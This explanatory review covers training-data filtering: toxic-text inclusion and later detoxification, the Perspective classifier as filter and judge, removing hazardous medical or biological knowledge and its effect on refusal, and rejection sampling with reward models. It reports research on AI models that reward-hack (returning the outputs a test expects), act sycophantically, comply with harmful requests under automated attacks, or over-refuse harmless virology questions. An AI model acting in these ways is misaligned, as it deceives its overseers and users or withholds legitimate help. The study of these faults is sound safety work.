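If developers can reduce toxic generation after pretraining, they have less reason to remove toxic text beforehand. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues at Harvard (2025) tested whether toxic text even makes a model easier to correct. They trained models with the one-billion-parameter Olmo-1B design on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture, with different random seeds.

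The team then tried four corrections. The simplest was a prompt asking for respectful output. The second was steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. The team trained a probe (a simple classifier) on each attention head, one of the small components that process text inside the model, to tell toxic text from harmless text. They then shifted the activity of the 30 heads with the most accurate probes away from toxicity by a small, medium or large amount. The other two corrections were supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones.

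The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Perspective scores toxicity from 0 to 100. A rise in loss on ordinary web text means the correction has damaged the model.

| Correction | Toxigen: clean | Toxigen: 10% toxic | RealToxicity-Prompts: clean | RealToxicity-Prompts: 10% toxic | Loss: clean | Loss: 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
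| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without correction, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model, but with every correction method, it was less toxic than the clean model corrected the same way. The advantage was large for DPO and small for supervised fine-tuning. Steering worked best at 10% toxic data. Above that, the steered models became more toxic again, though still less toxic than the steered clean model.

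The added text did little harm to general ability. Accuracy on MMLU was 31.2% for the clean model, 32.1% with 10% toxic data and 32.8% with 20%. Guessing would give 25%, however, so these models knew too little for MMLU to be a good measure of the effect. Detection improved steadily as the share of toxic text rose, which agrees with *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*.

### Why toxic text might make correction easier

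Li and colleagues propose an explanation based on how models represent concepts. A model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. A concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in that space. Because a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, some directions must overlap. Steering a model away from toxicity also disturbs any concept whose direction overlaps with the toxicity direction.

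The team measures this overlap as *entanglement*. If *v*<sub>i</sub> is the direction of feature *i*, with length 1, the feature's entanglement is its largest overlap with any other feature:

*E*<sub>i</sub> = max |*v*<sub>i</sub> · *v*<sub>j</sub>|, over all *j* ≠ *i*

A value of 0 means that the feature's direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 means that it lies on the same line as another. Three features in a plane are most evenly spread when their lines are 60° apart, which gives each an entanglement of 0.5. If two of the lines are only 20° apart, the third can be 80° from both, which lowers its entanglement to 0.17 but raises theirs to 0.94. Li and colleagues suggest that rare concepts tend to have directions close together, like those two, and that more training examples move a concept's direction further from the others.

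They tested this idea on a tiny model with four layers and four dimensions. Its training data came from three simple random processes, which each produced four distinct sequences, and each sequence counted as a feature. With 12 features in four dimensions, the largest entanglement must be at least √((12 − 4) ÷ (11 × 4)) = 0.43. They varied how much data one process contributed and trained ten models on each mixture. When that process was rare, its features were more entangled than the others. As its share grew, their entanglement fell towards the average for the other features, about 0.8.

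This toy model's result carries over to a real language model only by analogy. In Olmo-1B, Li and colleagues measured how accurately probes could detect toxicity, not how much the toxicity direction overlapped with others. The probes were on average about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained on 25% toxic data than in the one trained on clean data, and more attention heads had very accurate probes. This supports the idea that the model trained on toxic data represents toxicity more distinctly. But detection kept improving up to 25% toxic data, while steering worked best at 10%, so better detection can't fully explain how well steering works.

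### Does the result hold beyond this experiment?

Steering damaged the model trained on 4chan text more than it damaged the clean model. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.61, so the model gave each correct token, on average, only a little over half its earlier probability. Comparing the models at the same steering strength is therefore misleading, and comparing them at similar loss makes more sense. The 4chan model had a loss of 2.85 with medium steering, and the clean model had a loss of 2.88 with strong steering. At those settings, the 4chan model was still far less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). With weak steering, the two models also had similar losses, and the 4chan model was less toxic on both Toxigen (16.3 against 36.3) and RealToxicityPrompts (20.1 against 24.8).

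The DPO result avoids this problem because the two models had almost the same loss and the toxic-data model did much better on both tests. DPO is also closer to how developers usually correct models. However, it barely changed the clean model compared with supervised fine-tuning, so better-tuned DPO might narrow the gap.

4chan posts are not only more toxic than C4 but also more informal and conversational. The experiment had no model trained on C4 and an equal amount of harmless forum chat, which would have shown whether toxicity mattered. The toxic-data models also trained on more text in total. The experiment tested adding an extreme source to a fairly clean dataset, whereas a developer usually has to decide whether to keep toxic passages already scattered through a crawl.

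Li and colleagues also tested whether an automated attack could make the models comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time against both models. Under strong steering, it succeeded on 38.5% of 200 prompts against the toxic-data model and 46% against the clean one, a difference that could be due to chance.

Scale is the biggest uncertainty, since developers now train much larger models on trillions of tokens. The closest evidence from larger models is indirect. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Pretraining* that discarding unsafe text also discards useful information. They scored a 600-billion-token dataset for safety and used a language model to rewrite harmful pages with context and explanations. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child.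 They also added examples of refusing harmful requests and tagged unsafe passages. Attacks on their 1.7-billion-parameter model succeeded 8.4% of the time, down from 38.8%, but the model also refused some acceptable requests.

This result supports transforming toxic text over deleting it, but it provides little evidence about leaving raw toxic text in the data. The main comparison changes several things at once, and it measures compliance with harmful requests more than it measures abusive language.

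In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested variants of a filtered model from that project. These didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models, and prompts containing a few examples of bad behaviour could also overcome the filtering. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for precise knowledge, such as dangerous biology, than for tendencies such as toxicity. An insult requires no special facts, so a model could learn to produce one from text that no filter would flag. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models to test filtering of biological knowledge but not of toxicity, so the claim about toxicity is still a hypothesis. It is consistent with a result in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, where even with the strictest C4 filter, models given a toxic prompt had a 55% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation.

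### When the filter is also the judge

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* and *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* both used Perspective to select training data and to score the toxicity of generated text. This is common. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, including 29 that used it to filter pretraining data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. They argue that using one tool for both jobs hides its mistakes, because the evaluation repeats the filter's errors.

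Suppose that a classifier recognises open insults, misses subtle ones and wrongly flags harmless mentions of a minority. A developer filters the training data with it, then uses it to judge 100 outputs from each model:

| Type of output | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Openly toxic, flagged | 10 | 2 |
| Subtly toxic, missed | 5 | 5 |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | 5 | 1 |
| Total flagged | 15 | 3 |
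| Total actually toxic | 15 | 7 |

The classifier shows an 80% reduction, but the real reduction is 53%. Its score also improves when harmless text about the minority is lost.

Human ratings suggest that the real filters had both effects. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, raters agreed that filtering made models less toxic, so the improvement wasn't just an artefact of the scoring. But after strong filtering or steering, they judged most outputs with high Perspective scores harmless. Among the most strictly filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". The evidence that filtering reduces toxic generation is therefore strong, but the size of the reduction is less certain. The loss in detection doesn't have this problem, because the detection tests used labels from other sources.

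The 4chan experiment used Perspective to score outputs for toxicity, but not to filter the training data. The main risk in scoring outputs this way is that garbled text can score as non-toxic, which is another reason to check the loss alongside the toxicity score.

Using the same classifier to filter training data and evaluate the results can be reasonable when it favours the method that a researcher hopes to beat. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) compares a new way of reducing toxicity with ordinary filtering, and uses Detoxify for both the filter and the evaluation. The paper presents this as the best case for filtering, which makes it harder for the new method to do better. In other cases, switching to another classifier may not make the evaluation independent. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Detoxify was trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it shares Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.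 A more independent check would use human ratings, or a classifier trained on labels from people using a different definition.

Perspective's scores also changed over time because Jigsaw updated the model, and researchers had no way to keep using an old version. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment that rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%.

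A toxicity threshold can mean different things in different papers. DeepMind's filter kept 85% of C4 documents at a threshold of 0.2, yet two years later a filter with a supposedly looser threshold of 0.3 kept only 61% of its data. Updates to Perspective, the scoring service, may explain part of this difference, but the later pool also included pages that C4's word list would have removed. Hartmann and colleagues report that the service scored only the first 501 characters of its input. If a team submitted whole web pages, the scores may reflect only the opening lines. Publishing the retention rate and a sample of scored documents would make such filters easier to compare.

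Nobody will be able to repeat these measurements with Perspective after 31 December 2026, the closing date in Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to compare a new classifier with Perspective, but not to score the output of new models.

Any replacement also has to suit the text it will filter. When Arnett and colleagues applied a classifier trained on modern web text to books and newspapers, mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries, it gave higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters or ordinary words such as "army" and "fear". Word lists had similar problems. In one set of old newspapers, "bitch" always referred to a female dog or another animal. The team trained its own classifier. It planned to add warnings to mildly toxic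 passages and rewrite the worst ones, partly because digitised historical text is too scarce to discard freely.

### Choosing by intended use

The charity should probably choose a base model whose developers kept toxic text, then filter the answers that pupils see. The model could then still recognise abuse on the helpline. A developer with only one use in mind has a simpler choice. The recommendations below assume that the developer can test them, since most of the evidence comes from models with fewer than two billion parameters.

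| Intended use | What to do with toxic text | Main reason | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderating comments or recognising abuse | Keep it | Strict filtering weakened detection even after fine-tuning | Difficult examples from the real service, including its users' dialects |
| Chat assistant with preference training and an output filter | Keep what the crawl contains, but don't add more without a trial | DPO worked better on a small model that had seen toxic text | Toxicity and general ability after all later training, at more than one model size |
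| Writing text with no later correction or output filter | Remove the most toxic documents with a moderate threshold | A threshold of 0.7 cut toxic generation by 24% and question answering by 1.2% | Human ratings, and a model trained on a random cut of the same size |
| Open-weight model for many uses | Apply a moderate filter, or release filtered and unfiltered versions | Users can remove an output filter, but some will need good detection | Both toxic generation and detection |
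| Serving groups whose writing the filter often flags | Avoid word lists, and check any classifier on those groups' text | Filtering made models worse at predicting text by and about some minorities | Retention rate and prediction error for each group |
| Working with historical documents | Use a classifier trained on similar documents | A web-trained classifier reacted to capital letters and harmless words | A sample of removed pages, read by people who know the period |

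## Removing hazardous knowledge while keeping the ability to refuse

Filtering toxic text out of training data made models worse at recognising it, even after fine-tuning. Developers who filter out hazardous knowledge, such as how to produce biological weapons, could run into the same problem. They also want the model to decline requests for that knowledge, but a model that has never read about a dangerous subject might not recognise a question about it.

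A model without hazardous knowledge still needs to refuse hazardous questions, because otherwise it may try to answer them. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) tested a model after unlearning, which is further training meant to erase knowledge from a finished model. The model answered 8.4% of open-ended questions about hazardous biology correctly and refused 0.4%. Of its answers, 13.8% contained actionable detail, as rated by at least one of three judge models, compared with 45.0% before unlearning.

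The main evidence on filtering and refusal comes from Rathi and Radford (2026), *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in. Medicine has public exams that can be used to test a model, and it is closely related to biology, which a good filter should leave intact. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, with and without its medical text.

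### Removing documents or single tokens

A document filter discards a whole page if a classifier judges it medical, while a token filter keeps the page and acts only on its medical passages. Rathi and Radford tried two versions of token filtering. With *masking*, the model reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. With *removal*, the model isn't trained to predict them either, and a placeholder replaces each one so that the model never sees it.

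Labelling single tokens is harder than labelling pages. Rathi and Radford labelled tokens with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features that people can describe. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the mark to adjacent tokens with weaker activations to catch whole phrases, not just keywords. Running this tool on the full dataset would have taken too much compute, so they trained a small classifier to predict its labels.

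The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. According to the token classifier, 37% of documents were more than a tenth medical, so at least 19% of all documents were more than a tenth medical and still passed the document filter. When Rathi and Radford varied the strictness of both filters on 521-million-parameter models, they found that for the same loss of performance on medicine, filtering tokens reduced performance on biology less than filtering documents did.

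### How much medicine the models lost

Rathi and Radford expressed the loss of medical ability as a *compute slowdown*, which they calculated in three steps:

1. Train unfiltered models of several sizes, and plot their prediction error on medical articles against the computing used to train them.
2. Measure the filtered model's error on the same articles, and read off how much computing an unfiltered model would need to do equally well.
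3. Divide the computing that the filtered model used by that amount.

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token removal, so an unfiltered model would have needed less than 1/7,000 of the compute to predict medical text as well as the token-removal model did. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

The larger figure, a 7,000-fold slowdown, probably overstates the difference. If training text grew in proportion to model size, the largest model used only about 900 times as much compute as the smallest, so the figure requires extending the unfiltered curve beyond the models in the experiment. Prediction error is also biased towards token filters, because a model with no practice at producing medical words will give them low probabilities whatever else it has learned. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this problem for masking, and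 they also tested their largest models on questions.

On two medical exams, the document-filtered and token-filtered models all scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but not in other subjects. The difference between the filters was clearer when the models wrote their own answers to common health questions. Token filtering made correct answers 10 or 20 times rarer (the paper gives both figures), while document filtering had a smaller effect. For example, when asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the token-removal model wrote that a cold is a lack of heat.

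Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated the comparison on medicine with models of up to 1.03 billion parameters. For the largest model, the document filter and the token filter each covered 20% of the training tokens. The table shows how much each filter raised the model's loss compared with no filtering. For questions, this is the loss on the text of the correct answer.

| Test | Document filter | Token filter |
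|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | +1.27 | +3.04 |
| Biology questions | +0.44 | +1.01 |
| General web text | −0.02 | +0.06 |

Token filtering again removed far more medical knowledge than the other filter, but both damaged medicine about three times as much as biology. The token filter was therefore stronger in this comparison, though not clearly more selective. Rathi and Radford's comparison tests selectivity better because it matched the filters on medical loss. Even so, a token filter applied at full strength will probably damage knowledge of the neighbouring subject.

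### Teaching the models to refuse

For the refusal test, Rathi and Radford started with 1.8-billion-parameter models that they had already trained to chat. They fine-tuned each one to refuse health questions in one sentence and answer ordinary requests normally. They then tested the models on new questions of both kinds, and repeated the training with three random seeds.

The token-removal model refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The masking model refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model did badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

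That last failure depended partly on the form of the refusal. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to produce a single refusal marker instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model rarely refused ordinary requests and was only slightly behind the unfiltered model on health questions. Token removal still did best, so the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence against document filtering.

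These results seem to conflict with the evidence that models need toxic text to recognise it. Rathi and Radford attribute this to a difference between the two tasks. Most insults consist of words that also appear in harmless text, so a toxicity filter removes hostile uses of those words but leaves the words themselves. To detect toxicity, a model has to judge how someone is using familiar words. After token removal, medical terms are almost entirely new to the model, so it can learn to refuse whenever a question contains unfamiliar material. Detecting unfamiliar material is much easier than judging how familiar words are used, and it doesn't require understanding the question.

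To test this explanation, they trained probes on the models' internal activity. Probes on the filtered models separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as probes on unfiltered ones, and the gap closed as models grew. A second set of probes had to distinguish text about neurology from text about infectious disease. Both subjects were part of the removed material, so the probes could not use unfamiliarity to tell them apart. Probes on the token-filtered models did much worse at this than probes on the unfiltered and document-filtered ones. This fits the explanation, although the test used only the smallest models, with 61 million parameters, and larger ones might do better.

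A token-filtered model may therefore be able to refuse a whole subject but not to treat topics within it differently. If the charity used such a model, it could learn not to give pupils medical advice but might be poor at separating helpline messages about seizures from those about infections.

Rathi and Radford's ordinary requests came from a general set with the medical questions taken out, so they don't show whether refusal spreads to biology. Lee and colleagues found that refusal can spread to many harmless questions when a model has read about the dangerous subject. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to refuse questions about hazardous biology, and it also refused 48.2% of harmless questions about virology. They trained another version to refuse hazardous questions unless they followed a special marker, which users of the deployed model couldn't usefully supply, and to answer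 them when they did. Without the marker, this version refused only 30.1% of the harmless virology questions, but it also refused fewer of the hazardous ones, 87.9% compared with 94.7%.

Lee and colleagues measure how well a model confines its refusals with

selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on harmless questions ÷ refusal rate on hazardous questions)

A model that refuses both kinds of question equally often scores 0, and one that refuses only hazardous questions scores 1. The refusal rates above give 0.49 for ordinary refusal training and 0.66 for the version with the marker. To test whether knowledge was responsible, Lee and colleagues varied the share of correct hazardous answers in the training examples from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to be more selective (rank correlation 0.54).

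This suggests that knowledge helps a model make fine distinctions between requests it should refuse and requests it should answer, though a model without that knowledge may still make coarse ones. Neither experiment directly tests the other's findings, since none of Lee and colleagues' models had filtered pretraining data. Like an output filter, their method suits only models that stay on the developer's servers.

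### Filtering knowledge related to weapons

Two experiments from 2025 filtered text more closely related to hazardous knowledge. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as described in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They trained pairs of models from scratch on equal numbers of documents, drawing the filtered set from a larger pool to replace what the filter removed. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance. Scores for general knowledge, science, code and prose did not drop significantly.

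Filtering by O'Brien and colleagues had a larger effect on knowledge related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. Their 6.9-billion-parameter models scored no better than chance on a version of the harmful-knowledge test that hides the answer options, and had no visible loss of general ability.

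The knowledge was also hard to restore to those models. After fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text, they still had less of it than the unfiltered model. Methods applied after pretraining had failed with less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain.

Glarou and Jaggi got a much less reassuring result for medicine. Their billion-parameter models needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical articles after document filtering, or 230,000 after token filtering, to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model. The results probably differ because Glarou and Jaggi measured prediction error, while O'Brien and colleagues measured correct answers. A model can probably pick up the style of medical articles quickly without learning much medicine. The two studies also differ in subject, model size and filter,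 so it is unsafe to assume that either figure applies to a new case.

Filtering offers little protection if someone supplies the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer given a research abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, as it might when a model can search the web. Circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal activity on chosen subjects, largely prevented this. But no defence they tried worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

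Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested refusal. The first group did not train its models to follow instructions, and the second measured only what its models knew. Rathi and Radford did test refusal, but only with questions that had no accompanying text, so it is still unknown whether a filtered model would refuse a request that included the hazardous text. If the model recognises forbidden subjects because they are unfamiliar, a prompt that explains the unfamiliar terms might make it less likely to refuse.

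### Text about a subject and text that teaches it

All these filters may be mismatched to their goal, because they check whether text is about the subject, while the goal is to remove whatever gives a model the ability. Rathi and Radford say this of their own classifier, and point out that some text can improve an ability without containing any of the knowledge the classifier looks for. They cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up some French from scattered phrases in English pages. Their definition of medicine also left out public health, epidemiology and psychiatry, and pages on those subjects presumably teach some medicine.

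In their experiments, more accurate classifiers made better filters when each removed the same share of tokens. Chen and colleagues found the opposite. Their most accurate classifier, a large model that followed written instructions, had an F1 score of 0.96 (a measure that combines missed items and false alarms, where 1 is perfect), compared with 0.94 for a small fine-tuned classifier. Using the large model as a second check on the small one's decisions slightly raised the trained model's score for harmful knowledge, whereas using the small classifier alone lowered it.

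The difference may come from the test documents. Rathi and Radford tested their classifiers on pages from the dataset they planned to filter. Chen and colleagues had no labelled pages, so they tested theirs on a language model's answers to exam questions. They suggest that real pages differed too much from these answers, and that instructions alone may not have captured a subtle idea of harm.

To address the mismatch, Glarou and Jaggi removed documents and, at regular intervals during pretraining, trained the model to get worse at predicting a sample of them. For their largest model, recovering the removed knowledge then took about 2.1 million tokens of fine-tuning, up from 100,000. The loss on general text barely changed, though loss on biology questions rose a little more than with document filtering alone.

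### What to test before relying on such a filter

A developer should first check the classifier on labelled pages from the real pool, then train one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, and give both the same refusal training. The score for harmful knowledge should include written answers, because multiple-choice answers are easier to guess. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the biology part of the usual multiple-choice test, higher than either of Anthropic's models scored on questions from the same collection.

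Refusal needs its own test, with several kinds of request:

- questions about the removed subject, including some in everyday words, which may not look unfamiliar to the model
- harmless questions from the nearest neighbouring subject
- harmless questions about obscure but unrelated subjects, which a model might refuse simply because they are new to it
- requests that include the missing knowledge, in the prompt or through a search tool

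Lee and colleagues' selectivity measure works for the second and third kinds, as long as the developer also reports the refusal rate for hazardous questions. For an open-weight model, the developer should also repeat the tests after fine-tuning on text about the removed subject, and measure correct answers as well as prediction error.

As with quality filters, results from one small model aren't enough to judge whether filtering works. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) compared filtered and unfiltered models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The gap in prediction error widened with model size on the removed subjects and stayed small on the others. That is encouraging for filtering, but the comparison didn't include refusals.

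If some users have a legitimate need for the subject, permanent removal is probably the wrong choice. Roland and colleagues instead trained models that store each sensitive subject mostly in a separate module. Switching a module off had about the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data, and a provider could leave the relevant module on for a virologist. This method also works only while the provider controls the model.

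## Filtering a model's answers with a reward model

Most of the filters described so far select from text that people have already written. In fine-tuning, a model often writes the candidates itself and trains on the ones that a reward model selects. The result depends on both what the model tends to write and which answers score well, and in several experiments what the model tended to write mattered more.

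### How rejection sampling works

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes rejection sampling as very widely used but poorly documented. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the prompts. The simplest choice is to reuse prompts from an earlier stage of fine-tuning, although this can cause some overfitting.
2. Have the current model write several answers to each prompt, with enough randomness that they differ. Successful versions have used 10 to 30 answers or more.
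3. Score every answer with a reward model.
4. Keep the answers with the highest scores.
5. Fine-tune the model on those answers.

A team can then repeat the process with the new model. If the team skips the fine-tuning and only shows users the best answer, the method is called best-of-N sampling.

Step 4 commonly keeps either the best answer to each prompt or the best answers overall, regardless of prompt. In Lambert's example with five prompts, the best five answers overall include two to one prompt and none to another.

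The way developers train reward models is a reason to be careful with the second way. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. In the standard formula, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) use in *RewardBench 2*, the probability that answer *A* is better than answer *B* depends on their scores *r*(*A*) and *r*(*B*):

P(*A* is better) = e<sup>*r*(*A*)</sup> ÷ (e<sup>*r*(*A*)</sup> + e<sup>*r*(*B*)</sup>) = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(*r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*))</sup>)

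These probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt would leave them unchanged. Training therefore does not directly make scores comparable across prompts, yet keeping the highest-scoring answers from all prompts combined relies on comparing them that way.

### What a score can carry besides merit

Suppose the charity uses rejection sampling to improve its model's answers to pupils' science questions. Its reward model behaves as if it gave 3 points for a correct answer, 2 for agreeing with the pupil's guess and 2 for length. The model writes four answers to each of three messages:

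| Pupil's message | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers a wrong guess | Correct, short: 3 | Correct, short: 3 | Wrong, short: 2 | Wrong, long: 4 |
| Offers a right guess | Correct, short: 5 | Correct, long: 7 | Wrong, short: 0 | Wrong, long: 2 |
| Offers no guess | Correct, short: 3 | Correct, long: 5 | Wrong, short: 0 | Wrong, long: 2 |

Keeping the highest-scoring answer to each message leaves those that score 4, 7 and 5. The share of correct answers rises from a half to two-thirds, but every kept answer is long, and the one for the mistaken pupil confirms the mistake. Correctness earns more points than either agreement or length, but fewer than the two together.

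Keeping the best three answers overall selects those that score 7, 5 and 5. All three are correct, but none corrects a pupil, so a model trained on them could learn to agree with every guess.

A bias towards longer answers is a well-known problem in practice. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), a report on a model that the company Atla trained to judge other models' answers, says that language models used as judges tend to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own answers. Position can't matter for an ordinary reward model, which scores one answer at a time.

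Scores can also separate answers that are equally good. Malik and colleagues test for this with requests such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. Even a tiny but consistent preference for "red" would affect the training data, because rejection sampling uses only the ranking. If a share *p* of the model's answers are of the favoured kind and the model writes *k* answers to a prompt, the chance that the kept answer is of that kind is

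1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

A model that names all seven colours equally often says "red" 14% of the time. With four answers per prompt, "red" makes up 46% of the kept answers. If the fine-tuned model reproduces that share exactly, a second round raises it to 92%, and a third to more than 99.9%. Three such rounds narrow the output as much as choosing once among 64 answers. Real models imitate their training data less exactly, so the speed will vary, but each round can choose only from the variety that the previous round left.

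### Training 108 faulty models on their own answers

Africa and Mani, at the UK AI Security Institute, tested how this kind of training affects models with known faults. They fine-tuned seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to have one of four faults. They repeated this with different random seeds to produce 108 faulty models.

- Reward hacking means satisfying the checks on a task without doing the task, for example by writing code that simply returns the results a test expects.
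- Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour on many subjects after training on one narrow kind of bad example, such as risky financial advice.
- Spurious correlation means relying on an irrelevant cue, such as a mention of "ambiance" when rating a restaurant review.
- Sycophancy here means confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

For sycophancy, the training examples contained only users who were right and a model that confirmed their answers, much like the charity's best three answers overall. The resulting models were sycophantic in 78% of tests on average.

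Each faulty model then produced answers to new prompts, and Africa and Mani fine-tuned it on them. They compared seven methods of consistency training, which trains a model to agree with itself, and only some of these select answers:

- Two methods choose among several answers, using either the model's own confidence or a separate ranking model.
- One keeps an answer only if the model also gives a matching answer in another format.
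- One has the model revise a draft.
- One has the model grade a single answer and put the grade in front of it.
- Two train the model to respond in the same way with and without a misleading cue in the prompt.

The table shows how many runs made each fault less common. The last two columns come from separate tests, described below, and give the average change in percentage points in brackets.

| Fault | Seven consistency methods | One unselected answer per prompt | Best answer by an outside reward model |
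|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 111 of 175 | 14 of 20 (−7.1) | 13 of 20 (−6.2) |
| Emergent misalignment | 115 of 160 | 16 of 20 (−0.8) | 15 of 20 (−0.5) |
| Spurious correlation | 86 of 173 | 8 of 20 (+1.2) | 8 of 20 (+1.7) |
| Sycophancy | 43 of 174 | 6 of 20 (−0.7) | 2 of 20 (+1.5) |

Consistency training reduced reward hacking in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment in 72%, but sycophancy in only 25%. (The runs behind these percentages total 682. The paper's text gives the total as 602, apparently because it includes only half the runs of the last two methods.) Africa and Mani report that chance would produce each result less than once in a thousand times. Their test treats the runs as independent, but many share a base model, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that. Some of the 75% of runs without a reduction in sycophancy may have shown no change rather than an increase.

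Two further results limit how far these findings apply. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on average in an 8-billion-parameter base model, but fell by 0.2 in the version already trained to follow instructions. At 70 billion parameters, reward hacking increased in all ten runs, by 23 points on average, although it had usually decreased in smaller models. The larger models had only one seed each, and Africa and Mani call those results exploratory. Still, auditing a small model could have led to the wrong conclusion about a large one.

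The training also had effects outside the four faults. On StrongREJECT, a test of compliance with harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale where lower is safer, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs. (One paragraph of the appendix reads the scale the other way round and calls this an improvement.)

### Selection, or training on the model's own answers?

To separate the effect of selection from that of training, Africa and Mani had each model write one answer per prompt, always taking the most likely next word, and then fine-tuned it on all of these answers without scoring them. This reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment about as often as most of the consistency methods did. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training on model-written answers rather than from selecting among them.

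Results with different numbers of answers per prompt support this. With one 8-billion-parameter model, three of the methods reduced reward hacking by 15% to 22% when each prompt had only one answer, so there was nothing to choose between. With 16 answers, they reduced it by only 7% to 10%. The mostly flat score–goal curves mentioned earlier also suggest that selection did little.

It's less clear why training on a faulty model's answers would reduce its faults, and Africa and Mani say that a complete causal explanation is still missing. They suggest that reward hacking is brittle because it takes a different form for each task, while sycophancy is the same simple habit everywhere. The measured difference between answers from models of two sizes was about ten times as large on the reward-hacking prompts as on the sycophancy prompts. When a much larger model supplied half of the training answers,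 the reduction in reward hacking fell from 24.9% to 2.4%.

They also conclude that selection causes the increase in sycophancy, since the unselected answers didn't increase it on average. Their figures only partly support this. The four largest average increases came from methods that don't choose among several answers: two that use misleading cues (18.8 and 10.0 points), one that has the model revise a draft (7.8), and one that has it grade its own answer (6.0). Choosing by the model's own confidence raised sycophancy by 4.2 points, while choosing with a separate ranking model lowered it by 1.7.

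There may have been few honest answers to select. If a model is sycophantic in 78% of its answers to each prompt, three independent answers will all be sycophantic 47% of the time. In those cases, even a perfect scorer would have no honest answer to choose.

### The test with an outside reward model

The closest test to ordinary rejection sampling used a separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Four faulty models wrote several answers to each prompt, and Africa and Mani fine-tuned each model on its own highest-scoring answers. With five seeds per model, this gave 20 runs for each fault. The probability that chance would split the runs this unevenly was 0.263 for reward hacking, 0.041 for emergent misalignment, 0.503 for spurious correlation and 0.0004 for sycophancy. Only the sycophancy result remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

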